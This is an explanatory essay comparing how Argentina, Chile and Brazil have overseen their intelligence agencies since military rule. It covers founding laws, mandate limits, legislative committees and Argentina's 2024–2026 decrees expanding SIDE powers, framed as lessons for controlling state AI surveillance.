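# Intelligence oversight in Argentina, Chile and Brazil and its lessons for controlling state AI surveillance

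## The agencies the dictatorships left behind and the laws that reformed them

Intelligence oversight is the control of a state's intelligence agencies by outside bodies such as legislatures, courts and auditors. Argentina, Brazil and Chile built theirs after military dictatorships whose intelligence services spied on, abducted and killed political opponents. Each country now has a public intelligence law, a legislative committee that oversees the agencies, and some requirement that a judge approve the most intrusive methods. Serious abuses have also occurred in all three under elected governments, and the rules are still changing. In 2024, Argentina's government re-created an intelligence secretariat that Congress had abolished nine years earlier, and on 31 December 2025 it changed the intelligence law by emergency decree. Chile rewrote its own law in May 2026.

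This history is relevant to state AI surveillance, which is a government's use of machine learning to identify, follow, sort or draw conclusions about people. For example, police may use software to compare faces in street-camera footage with a list of wanted persons, or an agency may run social media posts through a model that labels the writers by their likely political views. The people being watched mostly do not know about it and so cannot object, as was already true of paper files and wiretaps. Argentina, Chile and Brazil have spent some forty years trying to control agencies that watch people in secret.

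### Intelligence under military rule

The three regimes shared a doctrine of "national security" that merged foreign intelligence, domestic intelligence and counter-intelligence (work against hostile spies) into a single hunt for "internal enemies". According to *Alguns aspectos da reforma da inteligência na América Latina* (Gill, 2012), these included independent leftists, liberals, independent trade unionists and peace activists. *Who's watching the watchers?*, a 2014 comparison by the Association for Civil Rights, an Argentine rights group, quotes the Inter-American Court of Human Rights as saying that the label extended to anyone who "genuinely or allegedly supported the fight to change the established order". An agency using that definition could target people for their opinions, or for opinions they were rumoured to hold, without evidence of a crime.

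Brazil's military government took power in 1964 and created the National Information Service (SNI) that June. Its chief held ministerial rank and reported to the president. The political scientist Alfred Stepan described an SNI office in every ministry, state company and university. The service had its own field agents and supervised the country's other intelligence bodies, but nobody supervised it. Stepan likened it to a fourth branch of the armed forces, or a state within the state. *Intelligence Oversight and Effectiveness in New Democracies* (Assumpção, 2020) lists its methods as mass surveillance, repression, kidnapping and torture.

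In Chile, a 1974 decree formally established the DINA (National Intelligence Directorate). It officially answered to the ruling junta, but in practice it answered to General Augusto Pinochet, whom its director, Manuel Contreras, briefed every morning at 7:30. The DINA ran secret detention centres where its agents tortured and killed prisoners. *Chilean Intelligence after Pinochet* (Matei and de Castro García, 2017) cites research estimating that it also had 20,000 to 30,000 informants, more than half of them in government offices. Contreras counted on suspicion to multiply their effect, since people stopped talking about politics at work when they thought a colleague might be an informant. After the DINA had Orlando Letelier, a former minister, assassinated in Washington in 1976, pressure at home and abroad led Pinochet to replace it with the CNI (National Information Centre), which carried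 on in the same way.

Argentina's state intelligence secretariat, known as SIDE since 1951, predated the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. It had always reported directly to the president, with no legal limits on its work. During the campaign against the left, the armed forces' own intelligence services gained influence at its expense, but Gill records that SIDE took a large part in the abuses, including killings. The services also worked across borders under Operation Condor, in which the region's military governments seized and murdered opponents who had fled to neighbouring countries.

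### Three exits from dictatorship

How each dictatorship ended decided which intelligence bodies the new government inherited and how much say the military kept over them.

Argentina's regime collapsed after it invaded the Falkland/Malvinas Islands in 1982, lost the war to Britain and lost all legitimacy. An elected government took office on 10 December 1983 and put a lawyer in charge of the SIDE. Civilians won the argument over the military's role fairly early. The National Defence Act of 1988 barred military intelligence from working on domestic politics, and the Internal Security Act of 1991 created Latin America's first legislative committee to oversee intelligence.

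The SIDE, however, survived largely intact, still reporting directly to the president and governed by secret laws. Elected presidents also made use of it, and in the 1990s its money topped up the pay of senior officials. Ugarte (2023), in *Las normas y estructuras de inteligencia en Argentina, Brasil y Chile*, reports a prosecution expert's estimate that these payments totalled 466 million pesos, then worth the same in dollars, between 1991 and 1999.

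Chile's military left power on terms it had largely written. In the 1988 plebiscite, almost 56 per cent of voters voted against giving Pinochet another eight years as president. Before handing over power in March 1990, the regime passed last-minute laws that protected the armed forces' budget and autonomy, and Pinochet remained commander-in-chief until 1998. The junta also dissolved the CNI and moved its property and some of its staff into the army.

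The new president, Patricio Aylwin, therefore inherited no civilian agency. Ugarte sees this as an opportunity, because Chile could build one from nothing, but it also meant that the only working intelligence services belonged to the armed forces and the police. In 1992 military intelligence spied on centre-right politicians. A civilian judge passed the case to the military, which closed it at once. In 1993 Chile created a small civilian directorate with 92 posts. Many of its analysts came from the left-wing parties of the governing coalition, and some had returned from exile.

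Brazil's generals gradually relaxed their rule from 1974 and gave way to a civilian president in 1985. The SNI remained until 15 March 1990, when Fernando Collor abolished it on his first day as president. For most of the next decade, the armed forces kept their intelligence units and a presidential secretariat kept a small intelligence department, with little coordination between them.

When Brazil finally created a civilian intelligence agency in 1999, some former SNI agents were still in the system. The executive placed the agency under the Institutional Security Cabinet, a ministry-level office headed by a senior military officer. President Dilma Rousseff abolished the Cabinet in 2015, but Michel Temer restored it on the day he replaced her in May 2016, and the agency stayed under military supervision until 1 March 2023. Seven weeks before that date, rioters had stormed the seats of all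 three branches of government in Brasília, including the presidential palace, where the Cabinet was responsible for security.

### The founding laws

Brazil legislated first, with Law 9.883 of 7 December 1999. The law created the Brazilian Intelligence Agency (ABIN) and, around it, SISBIN, a network of public bodies that share information for intelligence purposes. It requires respect for individual rights and makes Congress responsible for external oversight. Its weak point is how it defines ABIN's purpose, which is to gather and analyse information to advise the president. Ugarte concludes that virtually the only limit on what ABIN may look into is what the president wants to know. The law also does not set out the powers of the military intelligence services.

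Argentina followed in December 2001, during an economic and political crisis. Law 25.520 was the country's first public statute on the organisation of intelligence; until then secret laws had regulated even the SIDE's existence. The law renamed the SIDE the Secretariat of Intelligence and placed it at the head of a national system. It prohibited agencies from collecting data on people merely because of their race, faith, opinions or membership of lawful organisations, and it created the Bicameral Commission, a joint committee of Congress dealing only with intelligence. The agency remained directly under the president. Ugarte calls the law an undeniable advance, but a transitional one that still needed completing.

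The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, to send Congress a bill at the end of that year, and it became Law 19.974 in 2004 with nearly unanimous support. The law created the National Intelligence Agency (ANI), a small, mostly analytical body with 98 posts. It limits telephone tapping and other intrusive methods, which it calls special procedures, to a few purposes, requires a judge's permission, and has the police carry them out on the ANI's behalf. The armed forces had opposed giving the agency operational powers or the president too much control over it. They kept their own intelligence services, whose objectives the commanders-in-chief set within the government's defence policy. Ugarte praises the ANI's reporting line through the interior minister, who answers to Congress, because it gave somebody below the president political responsibility for the agency.

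Argentina reformed its intelligence service again after evidence emerged in 2014 and early 2015 of ties between intelligence officials and federal judges that had affected court cases. Law 27.126 of 2015 dissolved the secretariat and replaced it with the Federal Intelligence Agency (AFI). The reform reduced the agency's power by moving the technical work of wiretapping to the public prosecutor's office. But the AFI took over the old staff and equipment, and Congress gave it a new task, criminal intelligence on complex federal crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. Ugarte objects that this gave the agency a new reason to deal with the judges from whom the reform was supposed to separate it. A decree that year tightened the rules on reserved funds, which the agency may spend without public accounting. The next government repealed those rules in 2016.

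| | Argentina | Brazil | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military rule | 1976–1983 | 1964–1985 | 1973–1990 |
| Main agency in those years | SIDE | SNI | DINA, then CNI |
| Exit | Collapse after defeat in war | Gradual opening | Negotiated, after a plebiscite |
| Founding law | Law 25.520 (2001) | Law 9.883 (1999) | Law 19.974 (2004) |
| Civilian agency | SIDE (renamed 2001); AFI from 2015; SIDE again from 2024 | ABIN | ANI |
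| Superior at the outset | President | Institutional Security Cabinet | Interior Ministry |
| Legislative overseer | Bicameral Commission | CCAI, a joint committee | Committee of the Chamber of Deputies |

### What oversight consists of

Assumpção, following the British scholars Peter Gill and Mark Phythian, takes oversight to mean making sure that an agency's work as a whole fits its legal mandate and the standards the state expects of it, without managing its daily operations. The mandate sets out in law what the agency may do, for what purposes, and what it must not do.

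Controls can act before, during or after an operation. Prior control includes a Chilean appeals court judge's decision on whether an agency may tap a telephone. As a form of ongoing control, Brazil's CCAI may enter the premises and archives of SISBIN members after giving notice. After-the-fact control begins once an operation has ended or come to light, when auditors examine the accounts or a court tries the officials. A judge who acts beforehand can still prevent the intrusion but has little to go on except the agency's own account of its plans. A court may have the whole file years later, when it can no longer undo the harm.

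*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984), a study of the US Congress, draws a second distinction, between "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police patrols, legislators examine a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, to find and discourage violations. Under the fire alarm model, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions and complain (definition reproduced in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). McCubbins and Schwartz defended fire alarms as more efficient because outsiders do most of the monitoring. A legislature that rarely inspects its agencies may therefore still control them.

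Simon (2013) applied both models to congressional oversight of intelligence, where the case for alarms is much weaker. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can write to a legislator, but people whose phones an agency is tapping usually have no idea. Legislators will then hear of the tapping only if someone leaks it or a journalist or prosecutor happens to find the file.

Oversight in the three countries has nonetheless been mostly reactive. Matei and de Castro García found that Chile's committee tended to meet mainly when a crisis or scandal broke. This approach has occasionally worked. In mid-1993 Argentina's first committee investigated illegal spying on trade unions and student organisations and traced it to a directive from the Interior Ministry. The committee recommended repealing the directive, and the ministry agreed.

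### Whether oversight costs effectiveness

Scholars disagree about how democratic control affects the quality of intelligence. Assumpção calls an agency effective if it accomplishes its missions and efficient if it does so at the least possible cost. She argues that democratic control can hurt both, because extra procedures take time and money and wider access puts secrets at risk. Several new Latin American democracies also divided intelligence among many agencies so that none could monopolise it, which led to rivalry and poor cooperation.

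Even Ugarte, who wants much stronger oversight, thinks Chile's 2004 law restricted the ANI too much in one respect. The agency could seek special procedures only against terrorism, transnational organised crime and foreign or domestic spying, so it could not have used them to investigate a plot to overthrow the government. After a bomb exploded in a Santiago metro station in 2014, Gustavo Hasbún, a deputy on the intelligence committee, argued that the only way to fight terrorism was to let the ANI infiltrate criminal groups.

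Gill takes the opposite view, calling it naive to believe that agencies work better without supervision. He considers better intelligence one purpose of oversight. Ugarte's reason is that money and staff are always scarce, and a narrow mandate keeps them on real threats. American writers have made similar arguments. A Hoover Institution article notes that the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and considered fixing it essential to national security. Rascoff (2016) endorses oversight that promotes effective collection while limiting diplomatic, economic and privacy harms. That proposal makes the US president the overseer, though, which would work poorly in Argentina, where the presidency controlled the SIDE and was its main beneficiary.

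Two episodes in Argentina count against the idea that intelligence agencies are more competent when free from scrutiny, though neither proves that an active oversight committee would have led to better results. Before the 1982 war, Gill notes, military intelligence either had no part in planning the invasion or failed to correct the junta's misconceptions. After the 1994 bombing of the AMIA, a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, the SIDE received a role in the investigation and paid one of the accused 400,000 dollars to shape his testimony and divert the inquiry. A court later declared the proceedings void, and another court convicted the SIDE's former head of a cover-up.

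*Intelligence, Crisis, and Democracy* (Cepik and Ambros, 2014) is the most systematic comparison, covering one intelligence crisis each in Brazil, Colombia, South Africa and India. Cepik and Ambros found that crises led to more positive institutional change where outside control was stronger and agencies were more specialised. With only four cases, this finding is suggestive at best, and they call their assessment preliminary.

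Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of restriction as one. Hasbún's complaint, and Ugarte's about Chile, concern what the law lets an agency do, while Gill's point concerns whether anybody checks it. An agency can have wide powers and close inspection, or narrow powers and almost no inspection, and Chile after 2004 was nearer to the latter. These three countries offer little evidence that inspection itself slowed an agency down, partly because there has been so little inspection.

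### The limit of the evidence

The public record cannot show how often oversight prevented abuse in Argentina, Chile and Brazil, because it leaves out both the plans that officers dropped when a warrant was required and the illegal operations that stayed secret. For the same reason, the number of known scandals is not a sound basis for ranking the three countries.

Ugarte lists Argentina and Brazil, but not Chile, among the Latin American states that have had scandals over the political use of intelligence. Chile might be missing because it has a cautious law and a tiny civilian agency, or because any abuses there are harder to see. In 2015 reports emerged that Chile had paid Peruvian military personnel for information. Matei and de Castro García write that neither the president nor the defence minister reportedly knew of the operation.

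Argentina's committee was hardly more transparent. Its annual report to Congress is secret by law, and none of the long-serving deputies whom the Association for Civil Rights consulted had ever received a copy. In December 2012 the association and a partner institute asked the committee how many meetings it had held in three years and how many reports it had requested from the agency. The committee did not answer, and in February 2014 they went to court to get the information.

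## Legal limits on whom and what an agency may watch

An agency's mandate limits the purposes for which it may gather information, whereas a warrant permits one intrusive measure against a named target, such as a tap on a single telephone. If the law forbids an agency to gather information on people for belonging to a union, the ban covers every method, and a judge cannot lift it in a particular case.

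The difference matters most when an agency needs no warrant. An officer can sit at the back of a public union meeting and write down who spoke, or use software to collect public social media posts and sort them by topic, without entering anyone's home or opening anyone's letters. A rule about purposes is often the only legal obstacle to starting such work.

### What the three laws forbid

Argentina has the most explicit rules, in article 4 of Law 25.520. *Decreto 614/2024* (Boletín Oficial, 2024) contains the version in force until the end of 2025. Under that version, intelligence bodies could not carry out repression, hold powers of compulsion, or do police work or criminal investigation. They could not influence politics, parties, the media or public opinion, and they needed a court's permission to disclose what they learned about people. Most important for surveillance, they could not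 obtain information, produce intelligence or store data about people merely because of their race, faith, private actions or political opinions, their membership of parties, unions or community organisations, or their lawful activities of any kind.

The ban on police work by intelligence agencies has a practical justification as well as a liberal one, because secret intelligence work can ruin evidence, as it did in the AMIA bombing case. *Ley de declaración de nulidad del Decreto*, a bill by four opposition deputies including Paulón and Farías, cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2024 ruling on the bombing. The court found that intelligence agents had carried out searches without reporting or properly documenting them, which turned the later official search into "a mere fiction".

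Chile's 2004 law limited the ANI mainly through a short list of purposes for which it could seek special procedures. The list kept the most intrusive methods away from ordinary politics. But it applied only to those methods, so it did not restrict what the ANI read in newspapers or heard at public meetings.

Brazil's Law 9.883 requires respect for individual rights but has no list of forbidden targets like the one in article 4 of Argentina's intelligence law. The nearest equivalent is a 2022 Supreme Court ruling. In 2020 the Justice Ministry had compiled a dossier on hundreds of public servants whom it linked to anti-fascist groups, and the court held that kind of monitoring unconstitutional. Argentina's law also has a general clause, article 3, reproduced in vLex's *Ley de Inteligencia Nacional* (2021), which binds the intelligence system to the constitution's chapters on rights. But an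 officer can work out which files not to open much more easily from article 4 than from a general duty to respect rights.

### Why a mandate might work

The argument for mandates has three premises. First, the agency obeys its mandate, whether from conviction or fear of punishment. Second, the mandate is narrow enough that obeying it keeps the agency away from opponents, unions and the press. Third, the executive cannot rewrite the mandate alone, so a president who dislikes a limit must persuade the legislature to lift it. If all three hold, the agency will not spy for forbidden purposes, even if nobody inspects its daily work.

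Legal limits constrain an intelligence agency only if the law is clear, the agency obeys it, and the president cannot change it overnight. Events in Argentina have tested all three conditions since 2024.

### The leaked plan of 2025

On 15 July 2024 President Javier Milei dissolved the AFI by emergency decree and transferred its staff, property and budget to a re-created SIDE. The new secretariat had four bodies, for foreign intelligence, national security, cybersecurity and internal affairs, and its head held ministerial rank. The decree kept the clear ban on political surveillance, which still applied to the SIDE in 2025.

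In May 2025 the newspaper *La Nación* published extracts from what it presented as the SIDE's new National Intelligence Plan, which sets the intelligence system's priorities. *Estado del marco regulatorio de la inteligencia en Argentina* (2025), a report by ICCSI, a civil-society initiative that monitors the intelligence services, examines the leak. The plan's subjects of interest reportedly included anyone who sought to "erode" public trust in officials or whose actions might reduce confidence in the government's economic policies. Its terrorism categories included "exacerbated ideology" and "indigenous separatism". Environmental activists who opposed mining and similar projects could count as adverse to the national interest.

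ICCSI argues that these priorities, as written, breach article 4, because a critic of economic policy is expressing a political opinion. It filed a criminal complaint in June 2025 against the SIDE officials responsible, and in December the case was still under investigation. The president's spokesman acknowledged the document, but no other authority confirmed its contents, even in the criminal case.

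A second leak, in August, is better evidence of what the SIDE did. According to press accounts that ICCSI summarises, the SIDE's National Security Agency had written a report on opposition leaders, candidates and unions. It was dated the day before the deadline for electoral alliances in Buenos Aires province. It listed meetings, timetables, routes and gathering points, and gave no indication that any of them threatened national security. If the report is genuine, the SIDE was gathering information that article 4 barred it from gathering.

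### The directive on "vulnerable social groups"

*La Nación* also reported a secret SIDE directive to monitor the actions of "vulnerable social groups". This case is harder to judge than the August report because the agency could offer a defence.

Article 4 forbids surveillance of people *merely* for their opinions, memberships or lawful activities. A government lawyer could point out that poverty is not on the list of protected traits, and add that the state has good reason to know whether drug gangs are recruiting in poor neighbourhoods or whether somebody is planning violence at a protest. On that reading, the SIDE would be watching for a danger, and would watch these people only because they were near it.

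As reported, the directive selects people to watch by their social condition, and most of what they do is lawful. Suspicion of a particular gang would justify watching that gang, but not everyone it might recruit. ICCSI treats the directive as the means of carrying out the plan, which makes the innocent reading less plausible because the plan's threats included loss of public confidence. The question remains open without the directive's full text.

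Either way, the case shows a weakness in the word "merely". An agency can nearly always name a second reason for a file, such as possible unrest, and an overseer must then work out which reason was the real one. A warrant requirement would not help much, because an agency can do a good deal of this monitoring in public places and on open websites.

### How the government widened the text

On 4 December 2025 Milei approved a new National Intelligence Policy through *Decreto 864/2025* (Boletín Oficial, 2025). An ordinary decree was enough because Law 25.520 already gives the president the task of setting intelligence objectives. Most of the policy's ten guidelines, as summarised by the business daily El Cronista (2025), are conventional, such as countering foreign spies and protecting lithium and gas. But the policy also calls for monitoring disinformation operations that could erode social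 cohesion or influence elections.

Foreign governments do run such operations, and watching for them is part of an intelligence service's work. But to find election disinformation, someone has to read what people say about the election and decide which of it is false or coordinated. The policy was subject to Law 25.520, so article 4 still applied in principle, but in practice the SIDE now had an official reason to collect political speech.

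Four weeks later Milei rewrote article 4 itself through Emergency Decree 941/2025, dated 31 December and published in the Boletín Oficial on 2 January 2026. The table compares the new wording with that of the 2024 decree.

| Subject | Decree 614/2024 | Decree 941/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bans apply | No territorial limit | Argentine territory |
| Opinions, memberships and lawful activity | No obtaining information, producing intelligence or storing data | No producing "National Intelligence or Counterintelligence" |
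| Influence on politics, media and public opinion | Banned | Banned, except for counterintelligence |
| Repression and compulsion | Banned | Banned, except as counterintelligence, self-protection and apprehension require |
| Police work and criminal investigation | Banned, though a judge may exceptionally ask for help | The same, with the exception now inside the ban |

The small change in wording in the second row could matter a great deal. The old text made it unlawful to collect or keep a list of union members, whatever was done with the list afterwards, but the new text mentions only the production of intelligence.

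A court could reasonably hold that collecting the list already counts as "producing" intelligence, because the law defines "National Intelligence" as an activity that includes obtaining and gathering information, and Decree 941 left that definition unchanged. But the definition covers only information about defence, internal security and the nation's strategic interests. The decree also introduced a separate notion, the "intelligence investigation", meaning work to identify people and actions of interest to national intelligence, and critics fear that the ban does not reach it. A judge could read the agency's powers narrowly, but the SIDE can read them widely, and it will normally be the only party interpreting the text when an operation starts.

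The territorial limit has received less attention. Under the new opening words of article 4, the ban no longer protects an Argentine journalist or exile living in Madrid, at least from surveillance carried out there.

### Covert by definition, with power to apprehend

The rest of Decree 941 expanded the SIDE's powers and secrecy. A new article makes all national intelligence activity covert. The decree turned the national security agency into a counterintelligence agency and the cybersecurity agency into a cyber-intelligence agency. It also abolished the Defence Ministry's strategic intelligence directorate and moved its work to the military's joint staff. It created two networks, led by the SIDE, through which other state bodies must supply information. The SIDE's chief may dismiss the heads of its three operational agencies without cause.

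Intelligence staff may also repel attacks on their people, premises and operations, and may apprehend people. The clause on apprehension lists three settings: intelligence activities, court requests for help, and crimes caught in the act. Staff who apprehend someone must notify the police immediately. Taken literally, the clause allows an agent to apprehend somebody during an intelligence operation with no crime in progress and no judge involved. Marval's *Structural Changes to the Argentine Intelligence Law*, a law firm's summary, mentions only court requests and crimes caught in the act.

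The strongest criticism came on the day of publication from the Comisión Provincial por la Memoria, the public body that keeps the archive of Buenos Aires province's former political police. Its *Documento CPM frente a los cambios a la Ley Nacional de Inteligencia* (2026) accuses the government of creating a "secret police" whose plain-clothes agents could seize protesters, opponents or journalists without a warrant or a time limit and hold them in unknown places. The document also argues that the counterintelligence exceptions are so vague that they could cover unions and social organisations, and that the power to apprehend people is a matter of criminal law, which the constitution bars emergency decrees from regulating.

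Some of this criticism overstates the decree. The commission quotes the clause on apprehension but omits the duty to notify the police at once, a duty that makes secret detention harder to defend as lawful. Still, the duty is to tell the police, not a judge, and the decree sets no deadline for handing the person over. The critics have a stronger case on counterintelligence, which the decree defines to cover leaks of classified information as well as outside interference, and the actors involved may be "non-state". A reporter who obtained a document like the 2025 plan would be close to the central case of what the SIDE's counterintelligence staff must now prevent.

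In a statement quoted by El Cronista (2026), the SIDE rejected the criticism, saying that the decree removed the agency's criminal investigation tasks and that the country needed tools "immediately" to anticipate threats. It also denied that the decree changed the limits on what it may scrutinise, and accused *La Nación* of falsehoods. The claim about criminal investigation has merit, because the government did shift the national security agency from organised crime to counterintelligence after a new federal police department had taken on organised crime. The denial about limits is hard to reconcile with the two versions of article 4, unless "producing" intelligence is read to include collecting it.

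### How an emergency decree survives an inactive Congress

Before Milei, President Alberto Fernández also changed article 4 on his own authority. The original article contained an exception that let intelligence bodies take part in criminal investigations, which CELS, a leading Argentine human rights group, singled out for comment in *Avances en la legislación del sistema de inteligencia* (2016). Fernández removed the exception in 2020 by an emergency decree, published in the Boletín Oficial, that replaced the whole article. He wrote that the agencies' intrusion into court cases had corroded the legitimacy of Argentine democracy, according to La Voz de San Justo's *El Gobierno modificó la Ley de Inteligencia*. In 2024 Milei used the same kind of decree to let judges ask for the agencies' help again.

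Fernández's change protected people, and he may have thought speed justified making it by decree, but this meant the next president could undo it the same way. Milei's 2024 decree dropped another safeguard. The 2015 reform law, published in the Boletín Oficial, had ruled out "due obedience" as a defence for intelligence officers who broke their duties. The replacement article keeps their disciplinary, civil and criminal liability but omits the sentence ruling out that defence.

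Argentina's constitution allows emergency decrees only when exceptional circumstances make the ordinary legislative process impossible. The government must refer each decree to the Permanent Bicameral Commission, which is separate from the committee that oversees intelligence. The commission has ten working days to give an opinion, after which the chambers may take up the decree without one. Each chamber votes on its own resolution. Under Law 26.122, approval and rejection must both be explicit, and a decree is repealed only if both chambers reject it.

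A president needs a majority in both chambers to change a law by bill, but a decree stands unless both chambers vote against it, so it can survive simply because one chamber never holds a vote. The chambers also cannot amend the decree, so legislators who like the reorganisation but dislike the power of apprehension must accept or reject both.

Congress never debated the 2024 decree that re-created the SIDE. It did reject a companion decree on reserved funds, the first emergency decree that both chambers had ever voted down, so Congress can check such decrees when enough parties want to. Too few wanted to in January 2026. The government published Decree 941 during the summer recess, and nobody convened the Permanent Bicameral Commission before its ten days ran out. El Cronista put the opposition to the decree at no more than 121 of the 257 deputies. PRO, a centre-right party that had helped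 defeat the reserved-funds decree, said the changes could be positive but asked to see the protocols for using them. It also noted that earlier governments had changed the intelligence law in the same way.

A government in Brazil or Chile, unlike one in Argentina, needs Congress to act if it wants a new intelligence statute. Brazil's president can issue provisional measures with the force of law, but they lapse unless Congress converts them within 60 days, a period that can be extended once by another 60. Chile's president can issue decrees with the force of law only after Congress delegates the power. Brazil's intelligence mandate is so loose, however, that a president has less reason to rewrite it.

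### Congress and the courts in 2026

In Congress, Paulón and colleagues proposed a law to declare Decree 941 void, and the draft resolution *Proyecto de resolución* (Cámara de Diputados, 2026) would reject it under Law 26.122. There is no report that either chamber had passed a rejection by early December 2026. Members of the Bicameral Commission were still questioning the SIDE's chief about the decree in August, according to *Auguadra expuso ante la Bicameral de Inteligencia* (Pokorowski, 2026).

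Three deputies also asked a federal administrative court to suspend and annul the decree, according to El Cronista's *Presentan un amparo contra el DNU de Milei*. They argued that it regulates criminal matters and that nothing had prevented Congress from legislating. The urgency claim looks weak. The SIDE pointed to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but that happened after the decree's publication. The decree itself refers to two terrorist attacks of the 1990s and to the delay that ordinary legislation would involve. Its sentence about delay is almost identical to one in the July 2024 decree, issued seventeen months earlier, which makes it hard to tell an emergency from a preference for avoiding Congress.

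No court is known to have ruled on Decree 941, but courts have become less willing to accept other decrees. In June 2026 the National Electoral Chamber annulled Milei's decree on citizenship and migration (Perfil, *La Cámara Nacional Electoral anuló el DNU de Milei*, 2026). In August the Supreme Court struck down an article of a 2019 decree because the government had not shown real urgency (NoticiasNet, *La Corte Suprema ratificó que el Ejecutivo no puede reemplazar al Congreso*, 2026). In November Urgente24's *DNU 70* covered a Supreme Court ruling on one part of Milei's deregulation decree. Some experts thought the ruling's reasoning could extend to the rest of the decree.

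The August ruling is the most useful precedent for the deputies, but it came seven years after the decree it concerned. If the challenge to Decree 941 takes as long, the SIDE will work under the wider text until 2033. Even a victory would restore only the law as it stood on 30 December 2025, including the changes Milei made by emergency decree in 2024. ICCSI reports a separate constitutional challenge to those changes.

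## Legislative oversight committees

A legislative oversight committee is a small group of legislators who may see what an intelligence agency hides from everyone else. Leaks are less likely when a dozen people read the files instead of several hundred, and the opposition normally gets some of the seats. In exchange, members must keep what they learn secret. If they find something wrong, they can question officials, write a secret report or press colleagues to change the law or the budget, but they cannot show voters the evidence.

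Such a committee can also act when courts will not. *La bicameral de Inteligencia se reúne con Sebastián Pareja como presidente* (Política Argentina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Argentine judges had rejected dozens of suits against Decree 941/2025, which widened the SIDE's powers, because they found no concrete threat to individual liberties. Rejecting the suits on that ground does not settle whether the decree is constitutional. People under secret surveillance can seldom show a judge a concrete threat, but a committee can start asking questions without a victim or a lawsuit.

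### What each committee may see and demand

Law 25.520 gives Argentina's Bicameral Commission wide formal powers. The Commission can investigate on its own initiative, and the agencies must supply the information it requests, subject to article 16. Under that article, as reproduced by vLex, the president or a delegate decides case by case whether to authorise access to secret material. The Association for Civil Rights found in 2014 that a 2002 implementing decree had given this decision to the intelligence secretariat, so the Commission needed permission from the agency it oversaw. A summary by the Senado de la Nación Argentina (2017) still included the article 16 condition.

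The CCAI has a stronger right of access but poor means of using it, as Gonçalves and Bedritichuk (2024) explain in *Parliamentary Oversight of Intelligence in Brazil*. Both work for the Brazilian Senate, one as a consultant to the CCAI and the other as its secretary, so they know its routine first-hand but also have an interest in strengthening it. The committee's 2013 rules give members access to every file and facility in SISBIN, whatever the classification. But under the same rules, written requests to ministers must go through the governing board of the Chamber or the Senate, which can reject them. The rules set no deadline for replies and no penalty for withholding them, so the committee applies a thirty-day limit from the constitution. Members can summon a minister, who commits an impeachable offence by failing to appear without good reason, but they can only invite the head of ABIN,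 who knows far more about the agency's operations. Officials in SISBIN, including some at ABIN, have been surprised when the committee asked for full access.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has had a special committee on intelligence under the 2004 law, and in 2026 the legislature added one in the Senate. Ugarte, whom the Association for Civil Rights cites, considered the Chamber committee's powers modest because the law gave it no express power to investigate.

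| | Argentina: Bicameral Commission | Brazil: CCAI | Chile: two special committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and chair | Party blocs bargain over the seats and the chair | Six deputies and six senators, half of them automatic; the chair is automatic too | Each chamber forms its own |
| Secret material | On request, subject to article 16 | All SISBIN files and premises | Secret planning documents, reports and aggregate information |
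| Means of getting answers | Wide power to investigate | Can summon ministers but not ABIN's head | No express power to investigate under the 2004 law |
| Regular reports | Yearly, from the agencies | Only through a request by a chamber's board | Quarterly on the plans; yearly number of special procedures |
| Say over agency heads | Government must report appointments | None; the Senate votes on ABIN's head | President must report removals |

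Argentina's legislature has less say than it did over who heads the intelligence agencies. The 2015 reform required the Senate's agreement to the head of the AFI. Decree 941 only requires the government to inform the Commission when it appoints the directors of the main agencies, according to La Voz de San Justo's *El Gobierno oficializó la reforma de la SIDE*.

Staff also affect how much a committee can do. Argentina's Commission, which Congress created in 2001, began working in earnest only in 2004, once it had money for auditors and advisers. It then formed subcommittees on staff training, spending, wiretaps and the National Intelligence Plan. Brazil's CCAI had no staff of its own until 2013, so it needed a chair who already had a secretariat, and the job went automatically to whoever led a chamber's foreign affairs committee. The CCAI now has its own office and advisers, but the chair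 is still chosen this way.

### A secret plan in the Commission's hands

The leak of the SIDE's National Intelligence Plan in May 2025 set off the dispute over spying on the government's critics. The SIDE had already presented the plan to the Bicameral Commission so that members could follow how the agency carried it out, according to El Cronista's *Se reactiva el control de la SIDE por el plan de inteligencia*. The public learned no details until the journalist Hugo Alconada Mon published them. The president's office then denied that the plan contained the reported objectives, and CELS (2025) argued that only the Commission could check, because ordinary citizens cannot read a secret document.

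The Commission, then chaired by Senator Martín Lousteau, rejected the plan and sent the SIDE a series of written objections. Política Argentina reports that the SIDE never answered. The rejection had little effect because under Law 25.520 the Commission evaluates how the agencies carry out the plan but cannot veto it. In August 2026 opposition deputies were still trying to find out which version was in force.

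The Commission had the document and disliked it, but only a reporter with a leaked copy changed the public debate. This suggests that access may not be the main problem.

### The Commission under a governing-party chair

Decree 941, published on 2 January 2026, allowed SIDE agents to apprehend people. The Commission that oversees SIDE did not agree on a new chair until 12 May and first met under him on 14 July, more than six months after the decree.

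The delay came from a fight over the chair. In February, Martín Menem, the governing party's speaker of the lower house, promised the post to Cristian Ritondo of the allied PRO party. Karina Milei, the president's sister and the general secretary of the presidency, then insisted on Sebastián Pareja, her chief organiser in Buenos Aires province. Pareja got the chair, and a PRO senator got the first vice-presidency.

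Política Argentina lists thirteen committee members, five of them from Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, and two from PRO. The Peronists, the largest opposition group, have three deputies on it. As the largest minority, their senators claimed at least two seats but got one. Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, gave another to Carolina Moisés, who had left the main Peronist group months earlier and was at odds with its dominant faction. The governing party could thus influence which opposition senators would examine the government's intelligence service.

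Even so, the Commission immediately summoned the SIDE's chief, Cristian Auguadra. El Día's *La cita del jefe de la SIDE al Congreso sacude la interna* (2026) links the decision to a feud within the government. Pareja is loyal to Karina Milei, while Auguadra answers to her rival Santiago Caputo, a presidential adviser.

### The hearing of 25 August 2026

Auguadra had run the SIDE since December 2025, and this was his first appearance before the Commission. He brought two deputies and the heads of two of the SIDE's agencies. The session lasted about three hours behind closed doors, so public accounts depend on what the participants chose to tell reporters.

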